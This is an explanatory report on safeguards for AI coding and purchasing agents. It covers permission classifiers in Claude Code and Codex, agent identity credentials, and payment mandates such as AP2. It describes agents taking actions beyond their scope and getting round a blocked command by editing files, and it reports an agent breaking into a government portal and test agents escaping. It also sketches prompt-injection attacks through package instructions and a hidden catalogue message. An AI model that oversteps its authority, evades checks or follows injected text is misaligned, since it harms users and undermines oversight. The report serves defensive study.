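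The few actions that a user could never accept therefore need a stricter safeguard than a classifier, and many users of auto mode have added one. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, with deny rules. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health keeps auto mode from approving messages to other people. Manual review may well work better in these cases than it did in the experiment, because the prompts are few and the user has chosen to pay attention.

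### Harm in real sessions and staged attacks

The 89% catch rate in August suggests that the newer version misses less, though a planted command that is clearly dangerous may be easier to recognise than an overeager agent's shortcut. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

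This comparison can't show which mode is safer overall, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Anthropic does not report what share of sessions was flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean serious harm in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

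Outside firms tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks in the second test that were new to Anthropic, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement was not limited to attacks Anthropic already knew about.

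Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections, ten times each, against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With the checks bypassed, attacks on recent Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the protection came from the models. Ten repeats of one attack also provide less evidence than ten different attacks, and zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% for new scenarios of the same kind.

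Anthropic ran or paid for all of these tests, and it had a product to promote. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but asks for more independent confirmation. He suggests an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to use a second package to download some files before running the tests. The second package steals data, but the command looks like ordinary setup work. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, a limit that still holds when the classifier makes a mistake.

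### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's version relies more on such a limit. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain folders and run local commands but cannot reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a separate agent replaces the user in reviewing Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox, while the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720. The reviewer refused seven of them. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

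The reviewer refused 9 in 1,000 of the requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since people approve requests so readily. It caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour, close to Claude Code's 89%, although the two companies used different examples. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox and is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

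### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

Independent researchers found much higher error rates when they gave agents requests that left the scope open. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's March preview on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Of the actions that went too far, 81% got through. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

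In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the excessive actions, respectively. Claude Code's figure is based on only 24 actions, of which its checker missed 13. In two reruns on the same actions, it missed 10 and then 16. None of the three checkers blocked excessive actions significantly more often than acceptable ones.

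These results don't contradict the vendors' figures, because the benchmark's requests are deliberately ambiguous. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, a limit the request does not mention. For 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the deciding rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checkers had no way to apply it. They could still have detected that the request left the matter open, and Anthropic's March article lists cancelling a job that might belong to someone else among the actions auto mode should block. The tests therefore reveal a weakness, but it will affect everyday figures only as often as users make requests this vague.

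Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could touch, such as the user's files from one project in the development area. They had the same checkers review the same actions again.

| Product | Misses without the sentence | Misses with it | False blocks without the sentence | False blocks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
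| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter threshold cannot achieve and a stronger checking model did not. With the stronger model, Codex and Qwen Code missed as many actions as before or slightly more. Claude Code missed fewer only because the model returned a refusal instead of a verdict in the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

The added sentence changed the agents' behavior more than the checkers'. In 384 complete runs with it, the agents attempted no excessive actions. Claude Code left the system in the right final state in 94% of its tasks, up from 25%. One sentence at the start prevented mistakes that a check on every action had mostly let through. However, Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so every sentence was correct and complete, whereas a real user may forget a rule or never have known it.

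Even when the scope is clear, the checker must still recognise what an action will affect. A command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show who owns the job. In a common test procedure based on Qwen Code's checker, models that knew the rules still missed 60% of the excessive job cancellations. When they could also read the results of the agent's earlier commands, they missed 4%. Anthropic withholds the results of earlier commands from its classifier as a defence against prompt injection. Claude Code avoids this conflict in one case. When a command might discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the answer.

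The furniture workshop's owner could similarly add "only materials for jobs on the current order book" to the purchasing agent's instructions, and the checking program could read the order book directly instead of relying on the agent's account of it. The program would then have grounds to refuse a $480 order for timber that no job requires, provided neither the agent nor the suppliers could edit the order book.

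## Credentials for AI agents: what an identity document can settle in advance

Claude Code's checker can look for the user's wishes in the conversation, but a timber merchant's ordering system has no such conversation. An agent that deals with other organisations therefore has to carry evidence of who sent it and what it may do. Researchers and standards bodies are developing credentials to provide that evidence.

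### Identifying the agent and its principal

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. It would work like an aircraft's ID, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. Someone dealing with the system could use its ID to look up safety certifications, find out whom to investigate after an incident, or reach someone who can shut it down. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most worthwhile for systems that can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

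Such an ID does not show that a particular user sent the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, added the user's grant of authority. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this proposal as an extension of OAuth and of OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons. The proposal adds credentials for agents and translates permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce. Software can apply a limit such as "$500 an order" as written, but someone has to turn "known suppliers" into a list.

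The OpenID Foundation published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper edited by South (2025), in October. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, an agent should identify itself as an agent, instead of acting as if it were the user, and separately prove what the user has allowed it to do.

Many agents still use a person's login. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes private equity firms whose AI assistants log in as partners of the firm to examine possible acquisitions, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then attribute the agent's work to the partner or adjuster. If a prompt injection makes an agent leak a file, investigators cannot tell from the log whether the agent or the partner leaked it.

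A separate credential also makes an agent easier to stop. If the workshop's agent and its bookkeeping program share a key, cancelling the key stops both, so the owner may hesitate to cancel it on suspicion alone. With two keys, the owner can cut off the agent first and investigate afterwards, but has more credentials to manage. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities in company systems, which outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1.

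IDs could also help outsiders. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Services Australia could have learned whom to contact from an ID in the portal's logs, if the agent had presented one and staff had noticed the intrusion. In OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the product handles identification instead of the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, it signs every web request it sends, so the receiving site can verify where the request came from. An agent that escaped by another route, as OpenAI's test agents did in July, would probably send its requests unsigned.

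### One credential from issue to revocation

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes the life cycle of an invoice-processing agent. Contributors to the industry group's paper include staff of Google, IBM and PayPal. The workshop's purchasing agent could go through much the same stages.

The workshop first registers the agent under its own identity, along with its version and risk level. The agent receives a short-lived credential and a few rights of its own, such as reading the supplier list. Authority to spend money must come from the owner, and the agent can obtain it through OAuth token exchange, a standard way of trading one token for another.

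Suppose the workshop places its orders through an online purchasing service. When the agent needs to order hinges, the exchange goes like this:

1. The agent sends the authorization server, the program that issues tokens, a token representing the owner, a credential proving its own identity, and a request to place orders.
2. The server checks both credentials and confirms that the owner's grant covers the request.
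3. The server returns a new token that names the owner as the subject and the agent as the actor. It works for a few minutes, and only at the purchasing service.

| Part of the new token | What it contains for the workshop | What could change after the server issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The owner | The owner sells the business |
| Actor | The purchasing agent's own identifier | The vendor puts a new model behind the identifier |
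| Scope | Placing orders | The owner withdraws the permission |
| Authorization details | At most $500 an order, listed suppliers only | A thief takes over a listed supplier's account |
| Expiry | Five minutes from now | Nothing |

The server signs the whole token, so the agent cannot raise its limit by editing the token. The token names both the owner and the agent so that the purchasing service can identify whose money the agent is spending and distinguish the agent's orders from the owner's.

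The purchasing service can now refuse a $620 order without contacting anyone. But it would approve ten $480 orders, because each is under the limit. To cap the total, the service has to keep a running total, which a token signed beforehand cannot contain. The coalition's sample rule for its invoice agent also combines old and new information. It checks each payment against a maximum amount and a list of approved suppliers, both of which the company can set in advance. It also requires a risk score below 70, which depends on recent evidence.

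If tokens last five minutes, an agent may need 96 of them in an eight-hour day. The owner will not log in for each one, so the server needs a lasting record of the owner's consent to check at each renewal. Some organisations avoid frequent renewals by issuing long-lived tokens. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen agents in live systems use tokens that last four months, but the group recommends that tokens for most agent work expire within minutes.

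If the owner withdraws the grant on day 20, the server refuses the next renewal. The last token stops working within five minutes, or sooner if the purchasing service receives revocation signals. Withdrawing the grant may not always be necessary. If the invoice agent suddenly starts paying a new supplier much more often, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests that staff could disable automatic payments and require human approval. The agent could then keep reading invoices while staff investigate.

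Helper agents complicate revocation. The purchasing agent might obtain a narrower token for a helper that only reads timber prices. When the owner revokes the purchasing agent's grant, the helper's token should stop working too. That requires a central service that tracks every token in the chain, or a signal that reaches every service that accepts one of those tokens. In longer chains, the last service may receive only the final agent's name, with nothing to identify the person who started the work.

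### Keys that stay in hardware

An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a private key, and the agent's software has to prove at each request that it holds the key, so a copied token is useless by itself. The software still has to keep the key safe, and current practice is not encouraging. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. A separate survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

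Passkeys protect people from this kind of theft. A passkey is a private key, often held in a phone's or computer's secure hardware, that works only at the site the user created it for. But each use requires a human gesture, such as a fingerprint, so an agent working unattended cannot use one. Ganesan proposes a separate program, the authenticator, that keeps one key per service in secure hardware. The agent can request a signature from the authenticator but has no access to the key.

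The owner would use an ordinary passkey once, to sign a mandate. The mandate lists the services and actions open to the agent, the actions that need fresh approval, and an end date, which for the workshop could be day 90. The authenticator checks each request against the mandate before signing, and the service checks it again before issuing a short-lived token. When an action needs fresh approval, the owner receives a summary on a phone and signs a single-use approval for that action.

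The software around the model takes the service's address from the live connection and gives it to the authenticator. If a prompt injection leads the agent to a thief's copy of a supplier's site, the authenticator has no key for that address and the login fails. The same injection could still make the agent place any order the mandate allows.

Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so nobody knows how well the design works in practice. The design does not try to defend against attackers with administrator rights on the owner's computer. It also relies on the operating system to identify which program is requesting a signature, and Ganesan concedes that this check is weaker on some platforms. Where the check is weak, malicious software might get the authenticator to sign routine orders, though it could not forge the owner's approval for risky ones.

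### Proof of identity, authority and action

Suppose the owner disputes an order for $480 of oak on day 50. The merchant can show that the agent logged in that morning, which identifies the agent but does not prove that the owner had authorised the order. Even a valid authorisation would not prove that the agent placed it.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, set out this separation formally. Authenticating an agent does not imply that its request is authorised. A delegation doesn't imply it either, because whether a particular order is acceptable may depend on the item, the circumstances, the time and the current version of the rules. Their proposed evidence concerns one specific request. They define a relation R between a public statement x, which the verifier sees, and private information w, which only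 the agent's side knows:

R(x, w) = principal ∧ request ∧ context ∧ policy

The sign ∧ means "and", so R holds only if all four conditions do. The agent's side must know the secret behind the agent's public identifier. The request and the context must each match a hash in the public statement, and the request must satisfy the policy. The agent's side then uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the verifier that it knows a suitable w without revealing w.

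The first condition prevents another agent from reusing the proof, and the second prevents a proof made for a box of hinges from authorising a load of oak. The statement also contains a one-time number, so a verifier that records these numbers can reject a proof it has already accepted. The prototype built by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández covers only part of the model and leaves out the context, which is often the part most likely to change during a long job.

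Even with a complete proof, the agent's software could prove that one order was acceptable and then send another. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this as an open problem, related to the gap between time of check and time of use. In the workshop's case, the purchasing service could largely prevent this by carrying out the exact order it had verified, without letting the agent submit it again.

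Evidence of what happened has to come from records. Ganesan's authenticator writes one each time it signs or refuses a request, and links the records with hashes so that a deleted entry leaves a detectable break. Each service receives the latest hash with the agent's request, so it has a copy of that hash that the workshop cannot alter. These records would show that the authenticator had signed an order for oak, but the owner would need the merchant's records or a delivery note to establish that the oak arrived.

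### New models, copies and long jobs

A valid credential can help show whether an agent is still the one the owner tested, but it gives little information about how the agent will behave.

The *Singapore Consensus* of July 2026 had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents includes a principle of "traceable identity", under which credentials are limited in scope and duration and agents cannot transfer them to each other. Model developers should signal material changes, such as further training, and the deployer should then repeat the attestation. Bengio and colleagues call the companion report's findings exploratory, so the principle is better evidence of what experts currently recommend than of what works.

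The Coalition for Secure AI describes how repeated attestation could work. The agent comes with a signed list naming its model, version and provider, and a verification program compares the list with the loaded model. If they don't match, the agent immediately loses access to high-impact actions and its credential may be revoked. For stronger evidence, the agent can run in a protected area of a processor whose hardware signs a measurement of the loaded code. A verifier issues the agent's credential only after checking that measurement.

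Like SPIRE's checks, attestation of the workshop's own computer provides no evidence about a model on a vendor's servers, so the vendor would have to supply it. Even if the vendor's evidence matched, the agent's behaviour could still have drifted. A mismatch would not show whether the change was harmful, so the owner could then repeat the mock orders before letting the agent spend money again.

Copying also makes it unclear what an ID refers to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a principal has delegated. An ID for the model would cover every customer who uses it, while an ID for each process might last only minutes. The coalition recommends a lasting identity for the agent and a separate one for each running instance, with a record of the software versions. This seems adequate for the workshop. The owner and the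 merchant need to know who is responsible and which process to stop, and they can find out both without deciding whether an updated agent is "the same" agent.

Ganesan's design detects a copied key by including in each signature a counter that must keep rising. Suppose a thief copies the key when the counter for one supplier stands at 200. The thief's first order carries the number 201, and so does the real agent's next one, at which point the supplier revokes the credential. Until then the thief can order freely. The delay would be short at a service the agent uses several times an hour, but a supplier that receives one order a month might not notice for weeks.

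Long jobs create a problem even if the agent never changes, because the person who authorised it may leave. Suppose an office manager authorised the purchasing agent and leaves the workshop on day 40. Bengio and colleagues state that organisations need a clear policy for agents that outlive the session in which a user authorised them. They suggest that credentials might expire, transfer or require fresh authorisation, but don't choose among these options. Expiry would stop the timber orders that day. A transfer would keep them going, but the manager's successor might never learn what the agent had permission to buy. Fresh authorisation seems the best default because it gives the successor a reason to read the terms, and keeping the old credentials valid for a few days would avoid a shortage.

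### NIST's work and the agents it leaves out

NIST began its work on agent identity in February 2026 by asking for advice on a proposed project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked, among other things, whether authorization policies can be "dynamically updated when an agent context changes", such as when an agent gains access to new tools and data. Someone then has to judge how sensitive the data becomes when the agent combines it, and whether the user is entitled to the combined answer.

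The workshop could run into this if the owner connected the payroll to an agent that already reads supplier invoices. An employee might have good reason to ask the agent about unpaid invoices, but an answer that also drew on the payroll could reveal that the workshop will run out of money in March. The owner could treat a new tool like a new model, ending the current grant and issuing another. That is practical if tools change once a month, but not if the agent finds new tools during a task.

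The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. The demonstration project was then still being planned. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo draw on the responses in *Back to the Future*, a NIST post of 27 August. They find that organisations are repeating old mistakes with agents, such as sharing credentials, issuing long-lived keys and granting broad access. They also warn about approval fatigue and an MCP feature that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task, which an agent could misuse to request a password.

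The August post announced a sequel on principles for durable design. Booth (2026) continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Between the two posts, on 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

Booth and colleagues limited the initial project to agents inside organisations and excluded external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages could cover public-facing agents. This is a sensible place to start, since a company can register its own agents and choose how they log in. But it leaves out cases like a timber merchant receiving an order from the workshop's agent. The merchant has not registered the agent and may be unable to tell it from a person. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that this makes consumer settings harder, and add that the secure method must also be the easy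 one, or people will keep giving agents their passwords.

In the coalition's account, the merchant has two main options. It can register each agent in advance, which gives strong assurance but takes effort, or check signed, short-lived claims that arrive with each request. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a version of the second option in which sites verify an agent's signature against published keys. The signature shows which agent product sent the request, but not whether the workshop's owner wanted the oak. Signed payment mandates are meant to provide evidence of what the owner wanted.

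### Privacy and access to the open web

If every website required an agent to show the same ID, the sites could compare records and track its principal across the web. A timber merchant and a medical clinic, for example, could discover that they had the same customer. A central register that linked agents to their users would also be a powerful means of surveillance. Bengio and colleagues report that guidance issued in 2026 by the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a platform where people can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates, though these entries need not name the agent's users.

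Separate keys for each service would reduce the tracking, because the merchant and the clinic would see different keys. The owner would also have to avoid listing both keys in one mandate that both services could read. Zero-knowledge proofs could hide more. The workshop could prove that an order was within its limit without revealing the limit, which a merchant might otherwise use to set its price. But these proofs do not automatically prevent tracking. The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández computes the agent's public identifier directly from its secret, so the identifier stays the same and two merchants could match their records.

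Hiding the owner completely would prevent accountability, because someone must be able to find the owner when an order goes wrong. The workshop's login service could keep the link between the agent's identifiers and the owner and disclose it only in a dispute. The owner would then have to trust the login service with a record of everywhere the agent had been.

IDs could also create a "two-tiered web", a risk Otsuka and colleagues list among the limitations of the OpenID Foundation's proposals. Websites might serve agents from well-known companies and turn away a student's open-source agent running on a laptop, even if it did nothing wrong. The coalition advises giving unknown agents restricted access, such as permission to read but not to change anything, which would partly solve this. The advice fits Chan and colleagues' view that IDs are most useful where an agent can have large effects.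 Some sites will still block anonymous readers because automated traffic costs them money. But a timber merchant could let any agent look up the price of oak and ask for proof of authority only when one tries to buy it on the workshop's account.

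## Payments made by agents: authority signed in advance, checks at each purchase

A timber merchant that receives an order from the workshop's agent wants evidence that the owner agreed to pay for it. An ordinary card payment provides little such evidence, because card systems are designed on the assumption that a person pressed the "buy" button. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that merchants, banks and card networks do not routinely tell each other what a consumer has authorised an agent to do.

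Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to fill this gap. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Under AP2, the user signs credentials called mandates, which record what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. The first version dealt mainly with purchases the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases the agent makes later on its own, according to *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of the protocol by Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026).

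### What the owner signs

Suppose that on day 12 the workshop needs 200 hinges. The owner will accept them from either of two suppliers, for at most $480, and wants the agent to pay within a week. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate, which is for the merchant, lists the two suppliers, the acceptable hinges by product number, and the quantity. The Payment Mandate, which is for the companies that handle the money, lists the maximum amount, the two suppliers, the workshop's card, and the latest payment date.

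The owner reads both on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, and confirms with a fingerprint. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* does not allow a language model to run this screen. It assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

Both mandates are "open" at this stage because no order exists yet. Each contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies a mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key.

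Either the owner or the agent's vendor can sign the authorization. An owner signs with a credential from a bank or another issuer that merchants trust. A vendor shows the owner the terms and then signs with its own key. Vendor signing is simpler to set up, but each merchant has to decide which vendors to trust. The signature also proves less, because it shows only that the vendor claims the owner agreed.

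### One purchase under the mandate

On day 15, one of the suppliers offers the hinges at $2.30 each. The agent fills a cart, and the supplier signs the checkout for $460. The agent's software then makes a "closed" version of each mandate for this order and signs both with the agent's key. Both include a hash of the supplier's signed checkout, so neither will match if someone later changes the price or quantity.

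The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider (the wallet or other company that holds the card details) and receives a payment token. It then sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the supplier. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checks among the companies and requires ordinary code to carry them out, even at a company that uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

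| Who checks | What it checks for the hinge order |
|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | The signatures are valid, and the amount, supplier, card and date are within the owner's limits |
| Supplier | The mandate matches the checkout it signed, it is one of the allowed suppliers, and the cart holds 200 acceptable hinges |
| Supplier's payment processor | The token is for this checkout |
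| Bank that issued the card | Whatever it normally checks, such as available credit and signs of fraud |

The last row is outside AP2, which doesn't define or change how banks approve payments. The payment message can show that an agent took part, and the bank can still ask the owner to confirm.

The supplier then returns a signed receipt for the order, and its processor returns one for the payment. Together, the receipts and mandates show what the owner allowed, what the agent agreed to and what the supplier promised.

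The supplier and the agent's software have the checkout records, while the card network, if it took part, has only the payment records. In a dispute about the hinges, the network can confirm the amount and the payee, but it must get the list of items from someone else. AP2 describes automatic retrieval as something that would be useful, but the current version doesn't include it, dispute procedures, or rules on how long to keep records. The workshop should keep its own copies in case it changes vendors.

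### Purchases with the owner present

If the owner is available on day 15, the agent can present the finished cart for approval. The owner sees the actual hinge and price and signs the closed mandates directly. Payment follows within seconds of that approval, whereas an open mandate can be days or months old by the time of payment. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job when the owner is present, so mandates are most useful when the owner is away.

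Approving every cart would take up much of the time the agent is supposed to save. At three orders a day, the owner would approve 270 carts over the 90 days and might stop reading them, as the testers of Claude Code's permission prompts seemed to do. As a compromise, AP2 also lets a merchant or credential provider return an error when it can't tell whether an order meets the owner's limits, so that the owner can come back and approve that order.

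### Which limits a mandate can express

The hinge mandate covers one order. For a mandate that lasts all 90 days, the owner could use two further limits from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, one on how often the agent may pay (for example, once a day) and one on the total it may spend.

A hijacked agent limited to one order a day and $500 an order could spend at most $3,500 between weekly reviews and $45,000 over 90 days. A total budget of $12,000 would lower the 90-day maximum to that amount but leave the weekly maximum unchanged. If the owner allowed payments "on demand" instead of once a day, the agent could spend the whole budget before the first review.

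If the mandate allows two cards from different credential providers, each provider might count only its own payments, and the agent could spend $24,000 against a $12,000 budget unless the providers share their totals. A smaller problem is that AP2 defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50. If one program writes $500 as 50,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $50,000.

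| What the owner wants | Whether the standard limits cover it |
|---|---|
| At most $500 an order | Yes |
| At most $12,000 in total | Yes, if someone keeps a reliable total |
| Only known suppliers | Yes, as a list |
| 200 of either hinge | Yes, by product number and exact quantity |
| Payment by Friday | Yes |
| Delivery by Friday | No |
| A fair price for good oak | No, beyond a maximum price |
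| Only timber that current jobs need | No |

Even the limits in the "yes" rows can fall short. The item limit can't cover one list split across several orders, so two orders of 100 hinges would not satisfy a mandate for 200. A list of suppliers gives less protection if it includes an online marketplace because, as Aviv and colleagues point out, a user may approve the marketplace while an unseen seller supplies the goods.

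One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but it can check "near the main stage" only if the seller gives those seats their own product numbers. Developers can define new kinds of limit, such as a delivery date, but a merchant that does not recognise a limit has to treat it as failed. A new limit would therefore mainly cause refused orders until most merchants supported it.

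The owner must also choose how long a mandate lasts. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and its sample mandates expire after an hour. A 90-day mandate for a purchasing agent goes against this advice. Separate mandates for each week's materials would fit it better, though the owner would have to sign about 13 of them. According to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, the agent's software should let users manage their active mandates and notify them even when the agent works alone.

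### A valid order for unwanted oak

Suppose the owner signs the 90-day mandate anyway. On day 50, the agent reads a familiar timber merchant's catalogue page with a hidden message that the workshop's usual oak is about to be discontinued and that regular customers should stock up. The agent orders $480 of oak that no current job requires.

The merchant's signature on the checkout, the owner's on the open mandates, and the agent's on the closed mandates are all genuine. The amount is under $500 and the merchant is on the list. The bank sees an ordinary payment to a regular supplier. Nobody has altered anything since the merchant signed the checkout, so every check passes.

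The manipulation happened before the agent signed, when the mandates offer no protection. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AP2's first version, had already distinguished the protocol's strong guarantees about what the system executes from the agent's decisions, which the protocol does not constrain. Aviv and colleagues find the same weakness in version 0.2. They list 48 threats and rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of system. Manipulation of what the agent reads before signing scores 7.2 out of 10, which is the average of a conventional severity score of 8.3 and a score of 6.5 for features specific to agents, multiplied by 0.97 because the attack has been demonstrated but not seen in real use. The score ranks severity and does not estimate how often such attacks would succeed. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk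 threats, but on a system they had built themselves.

Someone at the workshop would have to notice the mistake. An employee might ask about the oak when it arrives on day 53, or the owner might spot the order in a weekly review. Otherwise, the mistake could go unnoticed until someone counted the stock. Catching it earlier would help only if the merchant still accepted cancellations or returns.

The workshop would probably bear the loss. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The owner gave the agent authority and received the oak. The merchant also delivered what it promised, so a complaint about missing or faulty goods would fail. Courts may treat a manipulated agent differently, since Congress wrote the definition with people in mind.

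The owner would have a better case against the merchant if the merchant had planted the hidden text, and might have a claim against the agent's vendor, depending on their contract. But the mandates and receipts would not help prove the manipulation, because they do not include the catalogue page, so the owner would need the agent's log of what it read. In most cases the signed records would favour the merchant, because they show that the order met the owner's terms.

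Eco, an outside payments company, writes in a companion article to its *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained* that the card's issuer bears fraud losses under Mastercard's scheme if the token was valid and the payment respected its limits. This is weaker evidence than Mastercard's own rules would be, and it does not settle who pays for an agent's bad decision.

The workshop could still stop the oak order before the agent's key signs it. AP2 suggests that ordinary code could check each closed mandate at that point. It would make sense for that code to compare the order with the workshop's order book, because no merchant or card company can see the book.

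### Registration and transaction checks at Visa and Mastercard

AP2 limits what an agent can do but leaves others to decide which agents to trust. The two largest card networks outside China start by making that decision.

| | At registration | At each transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa vets the agent and issues it a signing key | The merchant verifies the signature on the agent's request |
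| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Mastercard verifies the agent and gives it a unique identity | The agent pays with a token tied to that identity and limited by merchant and session |

Visa introduced its protocol in October 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the vetting covers trust and reliability. Visa says that when the agent visits a shop's website, its signed message indicates whether the visit is for product details or a purchase, and includes data that helps the shop recognise the customer. The merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks it against the agent's public key. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* state that this shows the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The signature can establish at each visit that the request is authentic and unaltered, but the source's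 trustworthiness depends on vetting that may be months old.

Mastercard's per-transaction check applies to the payment itself. Its *Agentic commerce framework* requires agents to register before using the network. Eco describes limits on Mastercard's tokens, which should make a stolen token of little use at another shop. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that in March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which links the customer's identity, instructions and purchase in one tamper-resistant record.

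Neither Visa's signature nor Mastercard's token would show that a registered agent was running on a new model. Both schemes would also have accepted the purchase of the unwanted oak, because a registered agent bought it from a permitted merchant.

### Know Your Agent

Know Your Agent (KYA) is a proposal to extend banks' "know your customer" checks to agents. Companies that sell identity verification promote it and would profit if merchants and banks adopted it. Their versions differ, but most combine a check at registration with a promise of later monitoring.

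At registration, a KYA provider would establish who built the agent, which person or business it acts for, and what that principal has allowed it to do. Much of this is ordinary checking of people and companies, which these providers already do. The information would help a merchant find someone responsible for a bad order.

The promised monitoring would check whether an agent exceeds its permission or starts to behave differently, and if so would lower its risk rating or suspend it. This is harder to deliver, because agents still lack the fraud records and regular habits that banks rely on. Detection also depends on what the KYA provider can see. It can't detect the oak order from logins alone. With access to every cart, it might notice an unusual amount of oak, but it would need the order book to know that the workshop had no use for it. A merchant considering such a service should therefore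 ask which data the monitoring uses and how many legitimate orders it flags.

### The standards in late 2026

Agents already make purchases, although the common rules are unfinished. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live agent transactions in July. It also cites Meta's statement that shopping is the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200. But Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 in August, so evidence about its security comes from specifications and test systems.

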